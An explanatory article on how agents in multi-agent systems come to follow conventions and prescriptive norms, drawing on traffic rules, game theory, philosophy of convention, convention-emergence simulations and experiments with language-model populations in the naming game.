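# Prescriptive Norms and Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems, and How Agents Weigh Compliance Against Punishment

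## Why do agents that share an environment need common rules?

In a multi-agent system, several agents act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. An agent is a person or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, such as a driver on a motorway, a robot in a warehouse or a software assistant that bargains for its user. When nobody directs each agent individually, much of the order in their behaviour comes from common rules. Some of these are prescriptive norms, which are rules about what agents must, may or must not do. Others are conventions, which are regularities that agents follow because they expect the others to follow them, though another regularity would have worked as well. Computer scientists call a system "normative" when norms explicitly influence what its agents do (*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, 2025).

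Agents with different goals still have to share information, services and space. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) argue that without rules, even the simplest goals may be impossible for everyone to achieve. Their example is driving without traffic laws. Each rule also takes options away, so a useful set keeps agents from interfering with one another while leaving them enough freedom to reach their goals. In *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019) point out that rules also save effort, because an agent that knows the norm for a situation can follow it instead of comparing every available action, which can take a program a lot of computation.

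### Which side of the road, and how fast

Drivers have to decide which side of the road to drive on and how fast to go. The law regulates both, but drivers treat the two rules very differently.

Drivers need to use the same side of the road as everyone else, but either side works. About 165 countries and territories drive on the right and 75 on the left, and Sweden changed from left to right on a single morning in September 1967. Speed limits are different because a driver who exceeds the limit arrives sooner whether or not others exceed it too, and some of the added danger falls on other people.

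Very few drivers seem to go against the traffic on purpose. *More than two wrong-way driving incidents recorded daily on English motorways* (Musa, 2026) reports 922 incidents in 2025. The true number is uncertain. When newspapers published similar counts in 2023, the roads agency, National Highways, cautioned in *Wrong way driving* (2023) that they came from unconfirmed reports. Nicholas Lyes of the road-safety charity IAM RoadSmart told Musa that some of these drivers had misjudged a turn, and that a "dangerous handful" may do it deliberately, to show off online or to escape the police.

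American data on fatal crashes support the same conclusion. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Fatal Wrong-Way Crashes on Divided Highways, United States, 2014–2023* (2026), nearly 70% of the wrong-way drivers had more than 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, the legal limit in every state but Utah, where it is lower. The odds of being the wrong-way driver were about twenty times as high for drivers aged 80 and over as for drivers in their fifties. Stolen cars, whose drivers may have been fleeing the police, made up 0.6% of the total. Fatal crashes probably over-represent drunk drivers, so these shares may not hold for wrong-way driving in general. Still, most of these drivers seem to have been confused or impaired, and it seems unlikely that many weighed the fine against the benefit.

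Speeding is common by comparison. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), 44% of cars exceeded the limit on motorways in 2024, as did 43% on roads with a 30mph limit. The department measures speeds where traffic flows freely, away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras, so the figures show how fast people choose to drive when little constrains them. It expects less speeding across the whole network. In Colorado, most people admit to speeding. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Most Coloradans speed on highways, new CDOT report says* (2026) puts the share who do so on main highways at least some of the time at 73%. People speed despite a real prospect of punishment. In England and Wales, 2.52 million drivers received a fixed penalty notice for speeding in 2022.

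Drivers almost never break one of these rules on purpose, but nearly half of them break the other when the road is clear. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation.

### The coordination game

A game in this sense has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, and it depends on every player's strategy. Shoham and Tennenholtz use two games, each with two players who choose between the same two strategies. In the tables below, rows are one player's strategies and columns are the other's. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

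The coordination game rewards the players for matching. With the road supplying the labels, it looks like this:

| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Keep right** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

A player's *best response* is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here, the best response is to keep right if the other driver keeps right and left if the other driver keeps left, for a payoff of 1 instead of −1. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody can gain by switching alone. This game has two such equilibria, everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right, and they are equally good.

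Two drivers who keep left could both switch to the right and lose nothing, but if either switched alone, they would crash. Sweden therefore had to switch all its traffic to the right at the same hour.

The more drivers follow a pattern, the more each driver gains by following it too. Suppose a driver expects a share *p* of oncoming cars to keep to their own right. Keeping right then has an expected payoff of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1, and keeping left has an expected payoff of 1 − 2*p*. Keeping right is better when *p* exceeds one half. When nine cars in ten keep right, a driver can expect 0.8 from keeping right and −0.8 from keeping left.

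This calculation leaves out legal penalties. In England, ignoring a sign and driving the wrong way can bring a £100 fine and three points on the licence, and courts can also try drivers who go down the wrong side of a motorway. But for a sober driver who knows which way the traffic runs, the fine matters very little compared with the prospect of a head-on collision. The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention on situations like this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis sees a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, which lasts because nobody has reason to depart from it while the others conform.

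Drivers need a common rule here even though their interests agree. A driver who has no idea what the others will do (*p* equal to one half) has an expected payoff of 0 on either side, and neither side guarantees more than −1, the payoff of the bad outcome. Any shared rule solves this problem, and it hardly matters which side the rule picks.

### The cooperation game

Agreeing on a rule helps much less in the other game, which Shoham and Tennenholtz call the cooperation game. It is better known as the prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which police question two prisoners separately and each must decide whether to stay silent or betray the other.

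| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −3, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −3 | −2, −2 |

In this game, cooperating means keeping to the speed limit and defecting means exceeding it. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the other defects, the player gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore the best response to either choice, so two self-interested players will both defect and get −2 each. This is the only Nash equilibrium, but both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 1 each. Mutual defection is also the only one of the four outcomes that could be changed to benefit one player without harming the other.

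In the coordination game, an established pattern is stable because anyone who leaves it loses. In the present game, even if cooperation has become a habit, each player can gain 2 by defecting. The gain is only 1 in a population of defectors, so the temptation to defect is greatest when everyone else cooperates. Similarly, a driver gains the most from speeding when all the other drivers are careful.

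Shoham and Tennenholtz compare the games by asking which rules the players would accept from a central authority. A rule would take effect only if every player accepted it, and the authority would then guarantee that everyone complied. In both games, the players have good reason to accept a rule that raises the payoff each can be sure of. In the coordination game, either "all keep left" or "all keep right" raises this payoff from −1 to 1. In the cooperation game, "all cooperate" raises it from −2 to 1.

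Even without a guarantee that the agreement will be kept, drivers who have agreed to keep right will go on doing so, because it is now their best response. The rule therefore needs no punishment. Players who have agreed to cooperate, however, each have a reason to defect even if they are sure the others will cooperate. Their rule seems to need punishment, such as a fine that outweighs the gain from defecting, unless something else changes the payoffs or the players have a motive that the payoffs do not include.

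The speed limit fits the cooperation game only if drivers do better when all of them slow down. There is some evidence for that from Wales, where most 30mph roads switched to a default limit of 20mph in September 2023. Browning (2026), in *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*, reports 299 police-recorded collisions on roads with either limit between April and June 2026, against 477 in the same months of 2023. The lower limit probably did not cause the whole drop. Lee Waters, the former deputy minister who oversaw its introduction, said that the figures should be compared with casualty trends on roads where limits had not come down. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* also records a 19% drop in collisions on all Welsh roads from spring 2025 to spring 2026, well after the limit came in. Safety is also only part of a driver's payoff, and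 someone who cares a great deal about time might prefer a road where everybody speeds.

A larger misfit is that 56% of cars on motorways kept to the limit at the Department for Transport's sites, which have no cameras. The table implies that every driver would speed when nothing prevented it. The payoffs may be wrong for these drivers, who risk their own lives as well as other people's and may fear an unseen patrol. Speed is also partly a coordination problem, because driving much faster or slower than the surrounding traffic is dangerous for the driver. Or many drivers may keep to the limit because it is the law. We cannot distinguish these explanations by counting passing cars.

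### Norm, violation, sanction and enforcement

Researchers use "norm" both for a rule about how agents should behave and for whatever behaviour is common among them. Morris-Martin and colleagues, for instance, use it in the second sense. From here on, "norm" alone means a prescriptive norm, which is an explicitly represented rule about what agents must, may or must not do. It may be in a statute book, a program's memory or an instruction to a language model.

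Some definitions of a norm include punishment. *NormGym* (2026), a test in which a newcomer must infer the hidden norm of an established community, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. This suits the test, since the newcomer learns partly from seeing who gets punished. But under this definition it is awkward to ask whether agents would follow a norm that nobody enforced, a question the wider definition leaves open.

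An agent *violates* a norm by doing what it forbids or failing to do what it requires. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that learn to respect norms, defines violations using a knowledge base, the set of facts from which a program draws conclusions. Suppose an agent must bring about *p* whenever *q* holds, such as having its headlights on when it is dark. It violates this obligation when *q* follows from the knowledge base and *p* does not. It violates a prohibition on *p* when *p* does follow. If *p* does not follow because information is missing, the agent therefore counts as violating the obligation but not the prohibition. An exception can also override a norm. An ambulance driver who exceeds the speed limit on an emergency call commits no violation if the rules permit it.

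A *sanction* is a reaction to compliance or violation that is meant to influence behaviour. It can be a reward, a frown or a fine, and a sanction that imposes a loss on the violator is a *punishment*. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) formalizes a sanctioning norm as a condition, a set of joint actions and the sanctions that follow if the agents take one of those actions while the condition holds. One example fines two agents whenever they choose different actions. They can still choose different actions, and the norm only adds a fine to the resulting state.

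*Enforcement* leaves violations possible but involves detecting them and applying sanctions. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes the alternative, *regimentation*, as making violation impossible by construction. Britain uses both on its roads. The law requires heavy goods vehicles to carry a device that limits their speed to 56mph. In 2024, 34% of articulated lorries exceeded the limit on 30mph roads, where the device does not prevent speeding. Only 2% exceeded the limit on motorways, and the Department for Transport suggests that the device may be part of the reason.

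A violation that nobody notices is still a violation, so the definition should treat detection separately. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), which studies competing language-model agents, makes this separation formal. One function takes the record of an agent's behaviour and returns 1 if the agent broke the norms and 0 otherwise. A separate mechanism determines whether anyone finds out and what happens next. Agents may report one another, and an agent that the system removes as a result earns nothing from then on. An agent that knows the norm can therefore consider how likely it is to be caught as well as what it would lose. Because violations can go unnoticed, an observer who never sees anyone punished for an action cannot conclude that no norm forbids it, as Morris-Martin and colleagues warn.

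### Where rules come from, and why agents obey them

In either game, a designer could write the rule in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied this approach for mobile robots in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, so that programs by different programmers could coexist. Two years later, they argued that it doesn't always work, because the designer may not know what the society will be like, the society may change, and working out all the rules beforehand may take too much computation. Agents then have to arrive at a rule by interacting with one another, much as software standards often spread before any official body adopts them.

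The other question is why an agent obeys a rule once it exists. In the coordination game, self-interest is enough. In the cooperation game, a selfish agent needs a reason from outside the original payoffs. Punishment is the obvious candidate, but it is unclear whether it is the only one. Morris-Martin and colleagues ask whether agents would still adopt norms if violations carried no punishment, and find no ready answer in the research on artificial agents.

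## How does a convention differ from a prescriptive norm?

In Britain, keeping left is both a convention and a legal requirement. If Parliament repealed the requirement, drivers would almost certainly still keep left, because each would expect the others to. If it repealed the speed limits, many people would probably drive faster. Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction between conventions and norms is this clear.

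### Lewis's five conditions

Lewis's definition, from the book *Convention* (1969), concerns a regularity, R, in how the members of a population behave in a situation that keeps recurring. Take British drivers who meet oncoming traffic, with keeping left as R. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, R is a convention if five conditions hold:

1. *Everyone conforms to R.* All drivers keep left. Lewis later allowed occasional exceptions, so a few wrong-way drivers do not abolish the convention.
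2. *Everyone expects everyone else to conform.* A driver who enters a blind bend relies on any oncoming car being on the other side of the road.
3. *Everyone has approximately the same preferences about all possible combinations of actions.* Drivers all rank traffic that keeps to one side, whichever it is, above traffic that mixes the two.
4. *Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.* If a single driver is still undecided, that driver wants to keep left, and all the others want the same.
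5. *Everyone would prefer that everyone conform to some alternative, R′, provided that at least all but one conformed to that.* Nobody can follow R and R′ at once. Keeping right is such an alternative, which makes keeping left arbitrary.

Lewis adds that these conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end.

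In a Nash equilibrium, nobody wants to change their own action. The fourth condition adds that nobody wants anyone else to change theirs either. In the cooperation game, where defecting stood for speeding, mutual defection is an equilibrium but not a convention, because each driver would rather the other slowed down and would then get 3 instead of −2. Mutual cooperation is not a convention either, because each driver would rather speed. So under Lewis's definition, driving on an agreed side of the road is a convention, but keeping to the speed limit is not.

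Critics have attacked nearly every part of this definition. Common knowledge is a demanding requirement for drivers, and Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Rules We Live By* (2006) that an established convention can survive without it, as long as each person expects the others to conform. Tyler Burge doubts that people must know of an alternative, since an isolated society's language would still be conventional even if its members believed, for religious reasons, that no other language was possible.

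Robert Sugden's objection matters more for the difference between conventions and norms. Suppose that when two people want the same thing, whoever already holds it keeps it. If fighting is worse than giving way, neither person gains by breaking this pattern. But each would rather that other people always gave way, so the fourth condition fails, even though property looks like a good example of a convention. If Sugden is right, a pattern can sustain itself despite some conflict of interest, so conflict alone does not prove that a rule needs punishment.

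### Does a convention say how people ought to behave?

None of Lewis's conditions concerns what anyone ought to do, which the philosophers Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor regard as a gap. If people in some society conventionally stand a certain distance apart when they talk, it seems natural to say that they *should* stand that far apart. Someone who comes too close may well get a reproachful look, but Lewis's conditions do not include sanctions either. Gilbert also describes a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though few of its members still send them. Lewis has to deny that this is a convention, because the members no longer regularly follow it.

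Lewis anticipated the objection about norms and replied that conventions tend to become norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out the argument, which applies to drivers as follows. Once everyone keeps left, each driver knows that the others expect and prefer this, and keeping left also serves the driver's own preferences. Other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both their own and other people's preferences, so the driver ought to keep left. Witnesses who see a car on the wrong side will recognise that its driver is acting against everybody's preferences, including the driver's own, and will tend to respond with punishment, reproach or distrust.

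Gilbert answered that this establishes only a tendency. Rational agents could have a convention in Lewis's sense without regarding it as a norm or trying to enforce it. If so, Lewis's definition leaves out what Gilbert takes to be an essential link between convention and "ought".

People seem able to break some conventions without blame. In Bicchieri's example, traders on the floor of a stock exchange signal with their fingers how many shares they want to buy or sell. Traders who ignore the code lose the chance of a deal, but nobody condemns them and they have no reason to feel guilty.

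Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, explains the lack of sanctions with a payoff table for a large group whose members all greet strangers the same way. Someone who uses a different greeting gets 0 instead of 1. Everyone else gets 1 − ε, where ε is a loss too small to notice, so they have little reason to punish. But a driver on the wrong side of the road may kill somebody. Lewis's prediction that sanctions will follow therefore seems right for driving and much weaker for greetings.

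Whether this counts against Lewis depends partly on what "convention" has to cover. If it has to cover the neglected thank-you notes, his definition leaves something out. If it only means a regularity that sustains itself, Gilbert's argument shows that a norm is something more, which a convention may or may not acquire. The narrower meaning is more practical because it lets us ask whether people also think any given regularity is binding.

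*The Rules We Live By* also distinguishes the "ought" of prudential advice from the "ought" of obligation. "You ought to keep left" can mean just that you should do so if you want to stay alive, and Lewis can account for that. "You ought to divide the cake equally" states a duty to be fair. The thank-you note is harder to classify, since failing to send one is hardly immoral and may do the guest no harm. Philosophers have not settled what kind of "ought" applies.

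### Habits, conventions and social norms

Bicchieri sorts patterns of behaviour by the beliefs and preferences that sustain them. *Empirical expectations* are beliefs about what other people do, and *normative expectations* are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. A person has a *conditional preference* for a rule if they want to follow it only when they have the relevant expectations.

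Wearing a coat in winter is a shared habit in Pittsburgh, because each person would do it even if the others stopped. A *descriptive norm*, by contrast, depends on empirical expectations alone. In the 1960s, many women took up the miniskirt because others were wearing it, but the trendsetters did not need anyone to follow them. Bicchieri defines a convention as a descriptive norm that people follow in a coordination game where anyone who departs alone from an equilibrium does worse. Traders, for example, use finger signals because everyone else does, and need no further reason.

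A *social norm* requires both kinds of expectation. It applies in mixed-motive games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests conflict but all can gain by cooperating. Some people comply only if they fear a sanction, while others may comply because they find the others' expectations legitimate or want to please. Moral norms apply whatever other people do. For example, a soldier cannot excuse murder by saying that other soldiers did it too, although "nobody else pays" is a recognisable excuse for not paying one's dues.

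On this account, a social norm can exist without anyone following it, as long as enough people know the rule and would follow it if their expectations were met. A convention, by contrast, has to be in use. The thank-you notes could therefore be a social norm that people no longer follow, which would explain why Lewis's definition does not fit them.

People can also avoid situations in which a norm applies. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and claim a favour in return. They hunted alone and in secret, because they would have had to share the catch with anyone they met. An observer who only counted acts of sharing would have missed the norm, although it explained much of what the Ik did.

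Conventions and prescriptive norms overlap in practice. Bicchieri expects conventions to become social norms when breaking them harms other people, which fits the way people blame reckless drivers. In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters get 2 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 for certain, and one who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag is worthwhile if the other hunter is at least 50% likely to turn up. Somebody is more likely to leave as the party grows, and the hunters may start to punish those who do. Conventions can also gain force by signalling status. Table manners in medieval Europe became a mark of the aristocracy, and a nobleman who ignored them met with contempt.

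### How a social norm changes the game

A convention solves a coordination problem that was there already. Bicchieri claims that a social norm does something different: it turns a mixed-motive game into a coordination game, at least for the players who care about the norm. The appendix to the chapter gives a utility function, which measures how good an outcome is for a player once the norm counts too. In words, it is:

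*utility = material payoff − k × the largest loss that a violation causes to anyone but the violator*

The loss is how much less the victim gets than if the violator had complied. The number *k*, which is zero or more, measures how sensitive a player is to the norm. A sensitive player dislikes both breaking the norm and being the victim when someone else breaks it.

Consider a prisoner's dilemma with these material payoffs:

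| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The norm tells each player to cooperate if the other cooperates, and it does not apply if the other defects. A player who defects against a cooperator reduces the victim's payoff from 2 to 0, a loss of 2. The defector's utility is therefore 4 − 2*k*, using the defector's own *k*, and the victim's is 0 − 2*k*, using the victim's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2. It beats defecting when 2 exceeds 4 − 2*k*, which happens when *k* is greater than 1. If both players have a *k* of 2, the game becomes:

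| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −4 | 1, 1 |

A player now does best to cooperate if the other cooperates, but still does best to defect otherwise, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, but the norm does not guarantee it, because each will cooperate only if confident enough that the other will too.

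If a player expects the other to cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating has an expected utility of 2*q* − 4(1 − *q*), or 6*q* − 4, and defecting has an expected utility of 1 − *q*. Cooperating is therefore better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The appendix says that a player should cooperate if the other is more likely than not to be sensitive to the norm, but a threshold of one half is too low for these payoffs, even if every sensitive player cooperates. For two players with the same *k* above 1, the threshold is (2*k* + 1)/(4*k* − 1), which falls towards one half as *k* rises but never reaches it. So two people who both care about a norm can still fail to follow it if each is only 60% sure that the other will cooperate.

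Experiments give this picture some support. When people play games like the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, many cooperate at first, and cooperation drops steeply once some players defect. Conditional followers would behave this way, because each defection makes them less confident that the others will cooperate. But the same decline could occur if players took a few rounds to learn that defecting earns them a higher payoff.

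The utility function also does not explain why a player has a high *k*. In the later chapter, Bicchieri attributes the defector's lower payoff to sanctions, whereas the 2006 book allows for people who comply because they accept others' expectations as reasonable. The payoffs could be identical in both cases, though it is debatable whether someone who complies only out of fear of sanctions is following a norm.

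### How a regularity becomes a rule

In Bicchieri's account, those who follow a social norm already believe that others think they ought to comply. Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi (1999) proposed how a mere regularity could give rise to such beliefs. They saw research on norms as divided between a view in which conventions emerge from rational choices and one in which an authority deliberately issues rules. According to Morris-Martin and colleagues, they connected the two by treating the norm as the belief that the community prescribes some behaviour.

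A new employee who notices that everybody in the office washes their own mug may do the same because it seems convenient. This is imitation, and it may stop when the employee is in a hurry. Alternatively, the employee may conclude that people in this office are *supposed* to wash their mugs, comply because of that belief, and perhaps disapprove of a colleague who leaves a mug in the sink. Other newcomers see the compliance and the disapproval and form the same belief, so the norm spreads without anyone in authority having to announce it. On Conte and Castelfranchi's account, the norm begins when people start to believe in the prescription, even if their behavior looks the same as before, and lasts as long as they believe in it.

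A norm can therefore rest on a mistake about what other people want. *The Rules We Live By* describes women who dislike wearing a veil but wear it because each believes that the others think she ought to. If they keep their dislike private, each woman may take the others' veils as a sign of deep religious conviction, which reinforces her mistaken belief. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

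### Can a norm emerge among agents with no concept of one?

Research on multi-agent systems is also divided between the two senses of "norm" that Conte and Castelfranchi tried to connect. Morris-Martin and colleagues call them the prescriptive perspective, which deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and the emergence perspective, which deals with common behaviour. Most studies of emergence in their 2019 survey take the second perspective.

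The behavioural sense still covers two different problems. In *Social Norms for Self-Policing Multi-agent Systems and Virtual Societies*, Daniel Villatoro Segura (2011) follows the sociologist James Coleman in separating conventions from *essential norms*, which require agents to contribute to a common good when they would rather leave the work to others.

Suppose the good is worth *V* to each agent, contributing costs *c*, and one agent's contribution produces a share *p* of the good. If everyone else contributes, an agent gets *V* − *c* by contributing and *V*(1 − *p*) by holding back, so holding back is better whenever *c* is greater than *pV*. For example, if *V* is 100, *c* is 10 and *p* is 5%, the agent gets 90 by contributing and 95 by holding back. If nobody contributed, everyone would get 0.

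This distinction is close to Bicchieri's division between conventions and social norms, but does not match it exactly, because some social norms do not help a group produce anything. Bicchieri's example is honour killing, which families may carry out to avoid disgrace although everyone would be better off if the practice ended.

Programmers also have to decide how to represent norms. With *explicit* representation, an agent stores the norm among its beliefs, looks it up in a shared external record, or does both. With *implicit* representation, the agent has only a strategy for choosing actions, which it adjusts by imitation or by learning from its payoffs. An observer then says that a norm has emerged when enough agents, usually 90%, act alike. Programmers generally represent laws explicitly and emergent norms implicitly, though some researchers also represent informal norms explicitly.

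Morris-Martin and colleagues cite a simulation in which selfish agents began to share because sharing earned them more. Researchers took this to mean that the agents had adopted a sharing norm. But an agent that maximises its payoff would have made the same choice without recognising any norm, so Morris-Martin and colleagues ask whether one can safely say that a norm has emerged.

Suppose agents on a virtual road record how well each side has worked for them and choose the better one, and after many encounters nearly all of them keep left. Strictly speaking, even Lewis's definition does not apply, since these agents have no beliefs about one another, let alone common knowledge. But Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which one can test by asking what somebody would do if circumstances changed. If the other agents began to keep right, each agent would start to do worse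 and eventually switch. Its behaviour depends on what the others do, so a convention seems to have emerged.

The same does not seem true of a social norm. Suppose the other agents changed their opinion of how one ought to drive, but their behaviour and all the payoffs stayed the same. Someone who follows a social norm might then act differently, but these learners could not, because nothing in their programs represents such opinions. Punishment doesn't change this. The agents learn to avoid a fined action because the fine lowers its payoff, much as they would learn to avoid a potholed road.

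Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest that a system could monitor its agents, detect an emerging regularity and record it as an explicit norm. Agents able to read the record could then obey or break the rule knowingly. Before the norm was recorded, an agent that deviated would have departed from a pattern, but it would have had no rule to violate deliberately.

The table below compares conventions and social norms with issued norms, which are prescriptive norms that an authority or designer sets. A rule can belong in more than one column, as driving on the left does in Britain.

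| | Convention | Social norm | Issued norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Precedent, agreement or repeated interaction | Repeated interaction, often with no identifiable beginning; sometimes an older convention | A decision by an authority or designer |
| **Representation** | Expectations about what others do; in simple programs, only a learned strategy | Beliefs about what others do and what they think one ought to do, often unspoken | An explicit rule in a statute, a shared record or an agent's memory |
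| **Need for sanctions** | None while the others conform, though people may punish harmful breaches | Informal sanctions move some people; others comply because they find the expectations legitimate | Little if the rule matches a convention; more if breaking it pays |
| **What a deviator gains or loses** | Loses by failing to coordinate; the harm to others ranges from negligible to fatal | Often gains materially at others' expense, but may lose approval or feel guilt | Depends on the rule: a speeding driver saves time, a wrong-way driver risks a crash, and either may be fined |

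## How do conventions arise without a designer?

A population of simple programs can settle on one side of a virtual road even if none of them knows what most of the others are doing. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed in 1997 that the programs need only meet at random, remember what each action has earned them, and switch when the alternative has earned more.

### The highest-cumulative-reward rule

Shoham and Tennenholtz imagine robots that have worked in a factory for five years when a new set of parts arrives. The robots can join the parts with either of two attachment widgets, both of which came into use three years ago. Either widget works, but if two robots choose different ones, fitting their parts together requires a costly conversion. The programmer could not have told the robots which widget to use, because neither existed when the robots were programmed.

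The programmer could still have given the agents a general rule for learning what works. Shoham and Tennenholtz require that such a rule not mention particular actions or agents, which excludes "use widget A" and "copy Robot 17". They also require it to rely on the agent's own experience, since a robot on the factory floor has no statistics about all the others.

At each step of the model, two random agents play the coordination game and get 1 each if their actions match or −1 each if they do not. Each agent then applies the *highest-cumulative-reward rule*. It switches to the other action if that action has earned it a higher total over the last *m* steps, where *m* is the length of its memory, and otherwise keeps its current one. An action the agent has not tried has a total of 0.

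Suppose there are four robots that remember everything. Robots 1 and 2 start with widget A, and robots 3 and 4 start with widget B. The process could go like this:

| Meeting | Robots | Widgets | Payoff to each | Who switches | Widgets of robots 1, 2, 3, 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | A, B | −1 | Both | B, A, A, B |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | A, A | 1 | Nobody | B, A, A, B |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | A, B | −1 | Robot 4 | B, A, A, A |
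| 4 | 1 and 2 | B, A | −1 | Nobody | B, A, A, A |
| 5 | 1 and 4 | B, A | −1 | Robot 1 | A, A, A, A |

After the first meeting, the two robots still disagree because both switch. In the third meeting, robot 3 keeps widget A because its earlier match offsets the new loss, leaving A with a total of 0 against −1 for B. After the fourth, robot 1 has a total of −1 for each widget and stays with B. The fifth lowers its total for B to −2, so it switches to A. From then on, every meeting scores 1, and no robot has a reason to change.

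Widget A won only because of who happened to meet whom. If robots 1 and 4 had met second, B would have had the first success. A robot can work out from its own payoff which widget its partner used, so with two options, the rule has the same effect as adopting whichever widget the robot has seen others use more often.

### How long it takes

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that if the agents' memory is long enough, the probability that they reach a convention approaches 1 as the system runs longer. Once the agents reach a convention, they never leave it.

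A convention can only spread so fast, because an agent that starts with the losing action cannot learn to change it until it meets another agent, and random selection takes a long time to reach the last few agents. With 100 agents, it takes about 260 meetings on average before everyone has had at least one, and with 1,000 agents, about 3,700. Under any rule that relies only on an agent's own experience, the number of meetings needed for all agents to agree grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of agents. The highest-cumulative-reward rule comes close to this limit. In simulations where agents remembered the last 3*n* steps, all of them agreed in fewer than 3*n* log *n* steps.

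In simulations with 100 agents, the less often agents reconsidered their choice, the fewer of 4,000 trials reached 95% agreement within 1,600 steps, even though waiting gave them more evidence. More trials reached agreement when agents forgot old experience. When they erased their memory each time they switched choices, 3,298 of 4,000 trials reached 85% agreement within 800 steps, compared with 3,010 when they remembered everything. Agents that reconsidered less often than about every 100 steps did better using only what had happened since they last reconsidered. Old experience is a poor guide because the other agents have changed since then, but an agent that remembers too little has too small a sample.

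Adding options slowed the process, but less than proportionally. Shoham and Tennenholtz had to more than quadruple the number of possible conventions to halve the number of successful trials. Sandip Sen and Stéphane Airiau later studied agents with several equally good combinations of actions. Morris-Martin and colleagues report that each combination emerged about equally often, and that agents took longer to reach a convention when they had more actions to choose from.

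### How much agreement is enough?

Some researchers use thresholds other than 90% for saying that a convention has emerged. Shoham and Tennenholtz used 85% of agents in some experiments and 95% in others. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reports thresholds from 35% to 100% in the literature. With only two options, a 35% threshold would always be met, because at least half the agents must share one of them.

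The higher thresholds also allow different amounts of mismatch. If 85 of 100 agents use one widget and 15 use the other, about 26% of random meetings still end in a mismatch. If the split is 95 to 5, about 10% do. A designer who needs the robots' parts to fit therefore needs to know which threshold a paper used before relying on its reported speed of convergence.

A single threshold for the whole population can also hide local conventions. Morris-Martin and colleagues describe a study by Hu and Leung in which small communities settled on different actions with equal payoffs, and no convention spread to everyone. This may do little harm if people rarely meet anyone from outside their community. Nearly every meeting would go well, but the population would still be counted as a failure if judged only by how many people used the most popular action.

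### Language models in the naming game

In the naming game, two agents each pick a name from a list and succeed if they pick the same one. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of 24 copies of a language model play it, with ten letters as the names. Their program paired agents at random and showed each one the rules and its own last five encounters. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt instructed agents to maximise their own points but did not mention a population, so nothing in it rewarded agreement among all 24.

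Every model tested formed conventions. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by the fifteenth population round, a unit of time that grows with the number of agents. The older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also settled on a convention, as did populations that could choose from the whole alphabet.

In the four-robot model, each letter should win equally often, but some letters won far more than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is consistent with a coin toss, yet all 40 of its populations settled on M. Llama 2 was also neutral at first, and 36 of its 40 populations settled on M. The evidence that populations favor one letter is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose populations split 26 to 14, because chance alone would produce a split at least that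 uneven about one time in twelve.

The bias comes from how the model reacts to its history. After failing with M and then Q, a Llama 3.1 agent returned to M 85% of the time. After failing with Q and then M, it returned to Q 45% of the time. Agents therefore began to favour M by their third encounter. Other agents then met M more often, succeeded with it more often and kept playing it. Testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed this bias.

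Larger groups make the outcome more predictable. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used pairs of words that often reveal social bias. They recorded how likely four models were to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated large populations by drawing from those probabilities. In small groups, chance could determine which word won. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

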